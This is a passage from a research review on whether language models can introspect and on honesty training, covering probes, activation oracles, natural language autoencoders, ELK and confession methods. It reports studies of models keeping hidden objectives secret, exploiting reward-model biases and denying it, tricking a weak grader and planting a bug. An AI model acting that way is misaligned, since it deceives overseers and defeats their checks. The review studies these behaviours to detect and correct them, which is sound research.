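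Aoki and colleagues tested four models, with probes at five depths. They compared the two scales using both the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence. The difference was significant in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, after correction for the number of tests. All the effects were small (below 0.5 standard deviations for the probe's output) and inconsistent across models and datasets. They conclude that the models showed no reliable control.

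Forty-five significant results are still too many to attribute to chance. Twenty-four of them, more than half, came from the sentiment data, which suggests an explanation other than control. The probe's output tended to rise over the conversation under every kind of score. That rise would give the model high scores on the normal scale and low scores on the reversed one. High scores resemble praise and could make the model's representation of the sentence more positive.

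Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by keeping the scale the same and telling the model either to maximize or to minimize the score. They used 42 scores, most of them based on directions with no obvious meaning or on how activations change from one token to the next.

When models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. But another model of similar skill moved those scores about as much when it wrote the sentences and saw the scores. Models can therefore learn from feedback which sentences raise a score, even when the score has no obvious link to the text, without access to the activations behind it.

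With a fixed sentence, seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, the two instructions moved the scores slightly apart, by 0.4 points in Gemma 4 31B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6 27B and 1.8 in Qwen3.5 27B. On this scale, 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of ordinary sentences. If the scores follow a bell curve, 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Baldelli and colleagues regard this as real but limited control. They compared each session with sessions that displayed random scores, and they can't rule out that the random scores had different effects under the two instructions.

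### What a decisive test needs

A decisive test of whether a model can report what is in its activations needs labels that can be read from the activations but not predicted from the input. Strictly speaking, ordinary text can't provide such labels. The model computes its activations from the text with fixed weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could compute the labels from the text.

One solution is to consider only a limited set of observers, as V-information does. The labels would qualify if other models and text classifiers couldn't learn them from the same examples. Some of Baldelli and colleagues' directions are good candidates because they come from the part of the activations that a separate sentence encoder can't reconstruct. The study used these directions only to test control, but they could also supply labels for a reporting task.

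Researchers could also make the label random by flipping a coin for each sentence and shifting its activation slightly up or down along a chosen direction. The text would then contain no information about the label. The shifts would have to stay within the normal range, since models that detect injected concepts often can't distinguish an injected concept from a strange prompt.

In either case, a linear classifier trained on the activations with the same number of examples should succeed. Otherwise, the model's failure could just mean that the task was too hard to learn. The relevant activations must also be present when the model answers. If the model succeeds, its reports should follow further changes along the chosen direction, and changes of the same size in other directions should have little effect.

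## Fine-tuning models to describe themselves

When a model can't report something about itself, researchers can train it on correct reports. If its accuracy then rises on new questions, the model may be drawing on its own states, or it may have learned facts about itself from the training examples, as an outsider could. To separate these explanations, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained one model, M1, to predict its own behaviour and another, M2, to predict M1's behaviour from the same number and kind of examples. If M1 predicts its own behaviour on new tasks better than M2 does, it has information about itself that the examples don't provide, which is a form of privileged access.

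### Predicting an answer without giving it

Binder and colleagues gave a model a text such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the word it would write next. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Because the question is about a property of that word, the model can't succeed just by continuing the text. The researchers also asked whether a number the model would write was even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning, and they compared its reply with its actual output on the original text.

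They trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others, with the same properties in both. The accuracies were:

| Model being predicted | By itself, before training | By itself, after training | By another trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4% | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Before training, the models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. After training, each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

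Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about ethical stances, such as seeking wealth, 76% of its predictions matched the new behaviour and 24% matched the old. A model with no preference would score 50% on each.

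The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer. It works out "Fuji" while reading the question and then finds the second letter, as it would for a two-step question. This would explain why training failed for longer responses, since models probably can't compose a whole film review internally before replying. They predicted the sentiment of a review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, no better than by always guessing the most common answer. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The training also did not consistently improve performance on broader tests of self-knowledge.

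If models do simulate their answers, the result provides little evidence about whether they can access their earlier states. A model that computes its answer again doesn't need a record of how it computed the answer before, just as the parcel model could work out its reply again from the addresses. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would count as privileged access, because M2's computation doesn't reliably produce M1's answer. But they point out that simulation wouldn't require M1 to represent anything about its own states.

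### Decision weights and tendencies

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between goods and services, such as two flats, according to random preferences, and asked the models about those preferences. For example, a model might learn to give floor area 2.3 times as much weight as natural light. The training covered 100 kinds of choice with five attributes each, and the examples showed which option to choose but not the weights.

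In a new conversation, the models stated how much weight they gave to each attribute. These stated weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights estimated from their choices, so the reports accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from earlier choices, because the conversation was new, or guessed them from what people usually prefer, because the weights were random. After Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for some kinds of choice, the correlation on other kinds rose to about 0.75, which accounts for a little over half of the variation.

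This second round of training also improved reports about choices for which the researchers hadn't instilled any weights. That result is harder to interpret because a model's ordinary preferences may resemble common human ones, which it could describe from general knowledge. Training a second model on the same reports, as Binder and colleagues did, would help show how much of the improvement depends on self-knowledge.

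Even when the weights are random, a model's accurate report of them may not depend on the process that makes its choices. Fine-tuning could change how the model chooses and also store a separate description, such as "I care most about floor area". The report would then be accurate because the same training produced both the choices and the description. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. To test it, researchers could alter the weights the model uses internally as it makes a choice, leave any stored description unchanged, and check whether the report changes.

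Betley and colleagues (2025) found something similar for broad tendencies. According to Lederman and Mahowald, models fine-tuned to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Bozoukov and colleagues (2025) later found that a single vector specific to the tendency could capture this effect. The vector may push the model both to take risks and to talk about risk. If so, the model could describe the tendency correctly without observing its own decisions, just as injecting a concept can make a model mention it without the model detecting the injection.

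### Training models to detect injected concepts

Untrained models detect injected concepts unreliably, but fine-tuning can raise the rate sharply. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models on 500 concepts. In half of the examples, they added a concept vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the model had to report the injection and name the concept. The other examples had no injection, a random vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, five of the models had these results:

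| Model | Detected, before training | Detected, after training | Named the concept, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in this test, but Gemma had a false alarm rate of 4% to 6% in another test that varied the position of the injection.

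The trained models don't detect every kind of change. Rivera and Africa tested vectors calculated in other ways and scaled to the same length. Gemma detected 91% to 96% of them when the method gave directions close to those in its training (average cosine similarity of 0.86 to 0.94). It detected 1% of vectors based on the first principal component, which had a similarity of 0.29, and no random vectors. These results fit the training, which taught the model to ignore random vectors. They also mean that high accuracy on injected concepts doesn't show that a model can report whatever else a probe might decode.

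Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and in all five the steering succeeded more often after detection training. In Gemma, the steering's success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The increase is partly because strong steering made the original models produce garbled text, which didn't count as a success. Still, a model can report a change in its activations without correcting for it. The training also harmed Gemma's other abilities. Its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

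### Training a copy to read the original

Researchers can also train a separate copy of a model to describe the original's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take an activation v from the original and add it to the copy's state h at a placeholder in the prompt, near the start of the copy's layers:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as whether the text was positive. Karvonen and colleagues trained the copy on about a million examples. These included questions about the original's instructions and tasks where the copy had to predict the words before or after a passage.

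They tested these "oracles" on models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Other models acted on a user's gender but denied knowing it when asked, and the oracle could often identify the gender. The oracles' training included no activations from the fine-tuned models. But the oracles often guessed wrongly, because nothing in their training taught them to express uncertainty.

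A copy has an advantage because its layers already use directions in much the same way as the original's. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured this by training several models to describe what activates a given direction in Llama 3.1 8B, such as the names of cities. A language model compared the descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features with existing labels. For whole activations, the score was the correlation between real activation patterns and patterns predicted from the description. Both scores are out of 100:

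| Model trained to explain Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (a copy) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The researchers conclude that a model's access to its own internals improves its explanations. But the older Llama 3 8B did as well as the copy, and the larger Llama improved greatly when they first fitted a map between the two models' activations. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a shared format, which a different model can also have.

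Li, Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to predict how edits would change its output. When the edit was a patched activation, Qwen got 64.0% of the predictions exactly right, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same task. Qwen's lead was larger (83.4% against 58.1%) when the models predicted whether removing a hint from the prompt would change a multiple-choice answer. This second task doesn't require access to an earlier activation, because Qwen can read the whole question and may simulate its answer, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

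In all these experiments, only the model that gives the explanation has new weights. An activation from halfway through the original enters this fine-tuned copy near its first layer, so almost all of the copy's layers can process it. In the original, only the later half of the layers remain, as when a bridge entity appears too late. The copy also receives the activation next to the question, while in the original, attention heads would have to carry the information to the place where the model replies. An oracle is therefore closer to a very large probe than to a self-report. In terms of usable information, V is everything a fine-tuned copy could compute, so an oracle's success is weak evidence of what the original's reporting process can extract.

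### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two copies of the model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, has to produce the activation again from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction ĥ, which the researchers measure by the share of variance explained:

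1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Training the copies on ordinary summaries of text gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can mention things the original model never wrote. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was a test, but the description of one activation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This doesn't show that Claude was unable to report such a suspicion, since the transcript contained only what it wrote unprompted.

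Interventions provide better evidence that the descriptions contain information the model uses. In another example, Claude's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the description of an activation so that even numbers brought a penalty, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. With this vector, Claude gave odd numbers much more often than it did without steering, and more often than with a random vector. The activation's effect was consistent with the description, but Claude itself had not mentioned the reward.

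### Descriptions that repeat the input

A description can also be correct without revealing anything that the model added to its input. If the verbalizer can recover the text from the activation, it can answer questions about the text from its own knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer that read the activations was right 64% of the time, as was an ordinary copy of the model given only the text. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave better results (68% against 61%).

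The researchers then trained models on facts about invented people, so that a verbalizer couldn't already know the answers. When the facts were also invented, such as a made-up favourite food, verbalizers never gave the right answer, and they still failed after being taught about similar invented people. A linear probe on the same activations was right 25% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information that a small probe could decode but a whole language model did not put into words.

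Karvonen and colleagues had more success with their own version of this test, which used invented people but real foods and sports. Their oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained open models. Since the prompt contained only a name and the facts were randomly assigned, the oracles must have read some information that the original had added. But the fine-tuned originals correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the same facts, so the original was a much better source than the copy here. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also warns that recovered text makes oracles hard to evaluate.

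The same concern applies to the description of Claude's blackmail test. The verbalizer is a copy of Claude, so it might recover the scenario from the activation and then infer that the scenario looks artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found fewer signs of suspicion when they made the scenarios more realistic, but that would happen whether the suspicion came from the original model or the verbalizer. They also steered the original model's awareness of being tested, and the descriptions changed as expected. This result is more informative because steering changes the activations directly.

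### What an outsider could find out at the same cost

Researchers disagree about how much better than an outsider a model must be at describing itself for its report to count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a report only has to be accurate and caused by the internal state it describes. In the paper's example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges whether it has a high *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

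Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. If you see a thermometer reading that someone took while you were asleep, you can correctly report that you had a fever, but you haven't introspected. By their definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They assume that the third party has no special knowledge of the case.

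In their experiments, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always called their temperature high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, and no model did better than chance. But temperature is unusually difficult to judge because it affects the choice of token after the network has computed its scores, so the network can infer it only from the tokens chosen. In principle, a model could detect that it had assigned those tokens low probabilities, which another model couldn't judge as well, but the experiments found no such advantage.

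Whether trained models meet the criterion depends on what the third party may do. Song and colleagues cite Binder and colleagues' result as some evidence of privileged access, and it is, if the third party is another model with examples of M1's behaviour. But someone who can run M1 could give it the original text and read the second letter of its answer. For short answers, this would take about as much computation as asking M1 for a prediction and be far more reliable, since M1's predictions were right less than half the time.

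Detecting injections raises a similar problem. An observer who sees only text can't match a trained model. But Rivera and Africa show that, if activations vary around their average μ in a bell-shaped pattern with covariance Σ, the best detector for a known vector v is the score

s = v<sup>⊤</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>(h − μ)

An observer who can read the activation h could calculate this weighted sum with far less computation than a language model needs. The model's ability to detect injections isn't introspection if Song and colleagues' third party may use such a probe and know which vectors to look for, but it may count as introspection if that access and knowledge are considered special knowledge.

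### Existing access or a new route

Some evidence suggests that training builds on access the model already has. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' study reported their weights with moderate accuracy before they were trained to report them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models not trained to explain themselves still gave explanations of their own answers that helped predict their behaviour better than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from the models' access to their written reasoning, but it also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which had no written reasoning.

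Models can also learn to describe themselves from a small amount of data. In Li, Guo and colleagues' study, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training features. This shows that the copy already had useful representations, but not that it already had a way to report them, because a model can quickly learn a new connection when the information is in a convenient form.

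Training a model to detect injected vectors looks more like creating a new route from the vectors to its reports. Rivera and Africa found that the original Gemma already transformed injected vectors regularly enough for a linear map to predict their effect on the last layer. Training changed where the vectors ended up, and the effects that the map predicted for the original model didn't trigger detection in the trained one. They describe this as redirecting an existing computation, but before training that computation carried the vectors through the network and led to almost no reports.

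*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple internal signals and found that this required changes at the position where the model gives its report. The heads it identified for detecting injected changes also helped somewhat with signals that arose without intervention, so training on injections may also help models report more ordinary information. The experiments don't show whether the models had privileged access before fine-tuning. The paper suggests training a different model to predict the original model's responses, which would apply Binder and colleagues' control to internal signals.

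## Training honesty when some information cannot be reported

A probe may decode information that never reaches the part of a language model that produces its answers. Developers who train a model to be honest usually assume that it already has the relevant information and withholds it, and a successful probe can seem to support this assumption. If the information isn't available to the model when it answers, penalizing the model for leaving it out may only teach the model to guess.

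### Honesty and access

Honesty is different from accuracy, since someone can sincerely give the wrong date for a battle. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) argues that many supposed tests of honesty in language models measure accuracy. On its own test, which measures the two separately, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure.

This distinction leads to a condition on what honesty training can achieve:

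1. A model is honest about a fact if its reply agrees with the information available to it when it replies.
2. The reply depends only on what reaches the position where the model writes it. If two cases differ in some fact but look the same from that position, the model will treat them alike.
3. Training pushes replies towards the labels. If the fact doesn't reach the reply, the model can still do better than chance by predicting the labels from surface cues in the text.
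4. If the fact does reach the reply, reporting it matches the labels better than any cue does, so the same training can teach disclosure.

The second step depends on training not building a new route to the fact. Training sometimes does build one, as when fine-tuning taught models to report injected concepts. This is easier if the model already uses the fact for something else, because some later computation already takes it as input. But the model may learn to use a surface cue even more easily.

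### Rewards with and without access

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, each with one statistic. It recalled 80 of the statistics from its training and invented the other 20. Of the invented figures, 12 have a decimal point, as in 37.4%, and so do 16 of the recalled ones. After each answer, a user asks whether the model made the figure up. The trainers know the truth, perhaps from a probe. They subtract one point for each false admission and L points for each invention the model denies. The total rewards are:

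| Reporting rule | Denied inventions | False admissions | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deny | 20 | 0 | −20 | −60 | −200 |
| Admit if there is a decimal point | 8 | 16 | −24 | −40 | −96 |
| Always admit | 0 | 80 | −80 | −80 | −80 |
| Report the fact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model with access to the fact can follow the last rule, which earns the most whenever the penalty L is above zero. If L is zero, always denying earns just as much, so the model learns to disclose because of the penalty.

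Without access, the model can use only the first three rules. As the penalty grows, the best one changes from denying everything to guessing from decimal points, and then to admitting everything. At L = 3, the model admits 60% of its inventions, up from none, but the increase comes from guessing by decimal points, and 16 of its 28 admissions are false. A test with decimal points equally common among invented and other figures would show that the admissions don't depend on whether the model invented the figure.

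Letting the model answer "I can't tell" helps. If this answer loses 0.25 points and L is 3, a model without access does best by giving it every time, for a total of −25. A model with access still does best by telling the truth. However, if other training has rewarded the model for hiding its inventions, it can keep hiding them by answering "I can't tell", for only a small penalty.

### Translating knowledge or predicting a human

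Even when a model has access to a fact, the training labels may not teach it to report that fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's devices. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere.

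The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer truthfully in cases too complicated for them to follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the point that contains the diamond and selects the description that fits. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

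In the simple cases, people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when something would fool a person, and nobody can label those cases reliably. Labelling errors make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training cases, the translator's answers contradict 10 labels, while a perfect human simulator's answers match all 1,000.

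The simulator must give the same answer whenever the actions and video are the same, so one proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a counterexample, in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person who saw the video would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the internal state without reporting what that state represents.

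In the vault example, unlike the one with invented figures, the reporter can read everything the predictor has computed. Its reports can still be dishonest, so access to the information is necessary for honest reports but not sufficient.

### Admitting factual errors

A simpler approach is to train a model to admit mistakes it can recognize, then test whether it also admits other things. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) call this self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. In each example, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, including the wrong answers.

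They then gave the model four long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, it had to book travel for a group of visitors but use only American Airlines, although the flights cost far more. Afterwards, they asked whether it had a hidden objective. They measured the replies with the F1 score, which is high only if the model admits most real objectives and rarely claims one it doesn't have. The score rose from 0 before training to 0.98 after. In response to follow-up questions, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before training.

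The model had access to these objectives because they were in its instructions, so the training made it more willing to disclose them. Some of the effect may come from weaker obedience, since admitting an objective breaks the instruction to keep it secret. In a separate test where system and user instructions conflicted, the trained model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues also warn that their method requires the model to be able to put its objective into words, which it may not be able to do for objectives it acquires through training.

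Another of their experiments used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. In one version of the training data, the model had to call its usual answer false and the correct answer true. This training produced almost no honesty about hidden objectives. In the other version, the labels followed the model's apparent belief, so it had to call its usual answer true. This restored much of the honesty, even though the labels were factually wrong. In the first version, the model had to admit errors it probably couldn't recognize, which is much like being penalized for not reporting a fact it can't access.

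Training the model only on the admissions, and not on the wrong answers, also had little effect, perhaps because the untrained model already answered honestly in that setting. When Li and colleagues trained a model only to give the wrong answers, its accuracy at judging its own answers fell from 99% to 72%. The full method may therefore work partly because it creates dishonesty and then corrects it.

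Training on wrong answers can make a model less accurate on simple questions. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested models on simple factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly. The original method led to errors on 43% of them, although Li and colleagues had found no significant loss on three difficult benchmarks. When Chaurasia, Tan and Li used supplied wrong answers in their own version of the method, the error rate was 48%. Training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 makes by itself reduced the rate to 11%, close to that of the untrained model.

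But the models trained on their own mistakes were much less honest in new situations than the models trained on supplied errors. In one test, the researchers gave each model an answer, told it to defend the answer and conceal any error, and then asked whether the answer was true. The model trained on supplied errors was 48 percentage points more likely to confess when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was only 5 points.

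One explanation is that a model believes its own mistakes and so has nothing to confess. Chaurasia and colleagues compared mistakes that GPT-4.1 made about 13% of the time with mistakes it made about 65% of the time. Admissions of hidden objectives were nearly the same after training on either set, which counts against the idea that the training simply becomes less effective as belief gets stronger. But the model never gives the supplied errors as answers, so the experiment can't rule out that even a weak belief in an answer is enough to spoil the training. The experiment also used only one test.

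### Better access or greater willingness?

When honesty training works, it may have given the model new access to information or made it more willing to report what it could already access. Checking whether the untrained model can report the information under other conditions can help distinguish these. Li and colleagues did this with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4. When they wrote the first words of its reply ("My secret objective is..."), it revealed every detail of the hidden objectives, compared with at most 40% when asked normally, so the information was available without honesty training.

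Wang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also seem to have improved willingness. They trained a model to report honestly in ordinary conversations, and its average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% in five settings unlike the training data. In three of these settings, the models had earlier been trained to lie about particular facts. The honesty training didn't cover those facts, so it couldn't have taught the models the true answers. The additional truthful answers probably came from information the models still had.

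A model trained to state a falsehood may come to believe it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving show that researchers often haven't established that such models believe the opposite of what they state. A model trained to claim that the sky is green, to use an example from a blog post on the paper, is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The paper surveys seven families of models and finds only limited evidence of such hidden beliefs in most of them. If a model has lost its original belief, making it more willing to tell the truth won't bring that belief back, which could explain some of the cases in which honesty training fails.

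The gains from OpenAI's work on confessions are harder to classify. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add a separate report on its own conduct after its main answer. Another model scores the report for accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model doesn't lose any reward for the task by admitting that it cheated.

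Confessions improved somewhat in new situations, but the model already confessed fairly well before this training. Among its failures to confess, the researchers found no deliberate omissions before or after training, only confusion and ambiguous cases. The trained model may therefore have become more thorough rather than more honest. Thoroughness can still improve access in a practical sense, if the model rereads its answer and notices a problem it had missed.

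In another experiment by the same group, a model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting lines with the wrong number of words. As it got better at this, its confessions became more reliable, and eventually it admitted nearly every error. This shows that a model can learn to deceive in its answers while learning to be honest in its confessions. The researchers did not run the same training without confessions, so it isn't clear how much the confession training contributed.

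Wang and colleagues also tried giving the model a marked block of text for honest replies, which they trained only to be truthful. This worked no better than making the model more honest in general. In the block, the model still lied about the facts it had learned to lie about elsewhere.

Researchers also need to check that an improvement depends on the truth of the labels. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* compared training on true labels with training on false ones. On unrelated questions about topics censored in China, both changed the model's answers in the same way. Without the false labels as a control, the change could have looked like a gain in honesty.

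### A reviewer inside the model

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to separate honest reporting from doing the task. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they could switch on and off. The model answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and ask for a review of the answer. The review ends with a verdict of "pass" or "fail".

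They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. For example, it believed that answers earned higher rewards if they mentioned a country's population in brackets. Half of the test responses contained behaviour that fitted one of these biases:

| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
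| Trained model, no adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares the adapter's 96% with a previous result near 0%, but the 96% is an average over both kinds of response, while the previous result is a rate of admission. The model without the adapter scores 50% on the same average. The ordinary Llama had no information about the biases, so it flagged 46.1% of the biased responses from visible signs alone. Training might also have taught the adapter to notice more of these signs. A fairer control would train the ordinary Llama on the same data and have it review the same responses, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments on self-prediction.

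The written reviews are better evidence of access. They often described the particular bias, and one included the words "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". None of the adapter's training data contained these biases, so the descriptions must have come from what the model had learned earlier.

This doesn't show that the adapter reads the states that produced the response. A model that has information about the bias could infer from the text alone why the population figure is there. In the best version, the adapter is also active while the model rereads the response, which changes the states the adapter reads. When the researchers left the original states unchanged, the average fell to 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data. They could test whether the adapter reads the original states by having it review similar text that the model hadn't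 written.

The adapter generalized well to most kinds of misconduct absent from its training, but it did very badly on invented statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may make up a figure without representing it as false. If so, this is a real case of the invented-figures problem. Training on such examples could improve the score by teaching surface cues or by connecting the model's reports to some internal difference between inventing and recalling, and accuracy alone can't show which happened.

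Dietz and colleagues tried to prevent the adapter from learning to imitate an outside reviewer. If someone who sees only the answer could have written the labels, the adapter can succeed by predicting that person's opinion, as the human simulator does. The researchers therefore gave the model two versions of its instructions, one neutral and one designed to encourage misconduct. Unlike an outside reviewer, the labelling model had information about which version produced each answer.

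A second personality seems unnecessary. *Ablating Split Personality Training*, a later study by a member of the team, found that ordinary follow-up questions from a user worked equally well and that training with them was two to three times faster. Dropping the written review didn't reduce accuracy either.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

In the methods described so far, a model reports on what it has done. Training it to reflect can also change what it does when nobody asks for a report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues call their method for doing this counterfactual reflection training. They reasoned that a model thinks partly with representations of words it might say, so if it learns to mention honesty when interrupted, related concepts may become active even when nobody interrupts.

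Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks, stopped each at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To create the target reflections, they gave the same model a set of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply them to the situation. They removed the principles from the training examples and trained the model only on the reflections, not on its actions in the tasks.

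The model was tested on two benchmarks, neither of which included a prompt to reflect. In the fabrication benchmark, an agent has failed to find a software bug and has planted one itself, and the model must summarize the agent's progress. In the deception benchmark, the model plays a professional role with hidden instructions to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win a larger fee. Another model scored each reply from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

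After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the J-space, the part of the activations tied to words the model may later say. The researchers then removed the J-lens vectors for these and similar words, 176 of them for the first benchmark and 63 for the second:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Before, vectors removed | After, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
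| Fabrication | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Deception | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fabrication benchmark, removing the vectors eliminated most of the improvement without affecting the original model. The deception result is less clear, because removing the vectors also made the original model more dishonest. The trained model scored 0.33 lower than the original with the vectors in place and 0.25 lower with them removed from both models, so most of the benefit on this benchmark doesn't seem to depend on them.

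Removing vectors for words like "honestly" might also make an admission harder to express, whatever the model was considering beforehand. The original model's unchanged score doesn't rule this out, since that model made fewer full admissions to begin with. The researchers could test this by removing the vectors only while the model reads the transcript and restoring them before it writes.

The planted bug and the hidden instructions were both in the text the model read, so the training seems to have changed which considerations influenced its behaviour rather than which facts it could access.

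### Probes as a source of labels

Human labels are least useful when something fools people, which is also when a translator and a human simulator would give different answers. Probes might help, because they don't depend on how convincing an answer looks. *Avoiding AI Deception* argues for training with lie detectors for this reason. Human raters sometimes reward pleasing falsehoods, but simple probes can identify 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and check far more answers than people can.

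These advantages depend on the probe decoding what the model represents as true. A probe trained only on cases that people can judge may instead decode what a person would believe. Even a perfect probe can label facts that the model cannot report, and training on those labels would again reward guessing. Trainers could check for this problem by editing the model's representation of a fact, as in the earlier tests of self-reports.

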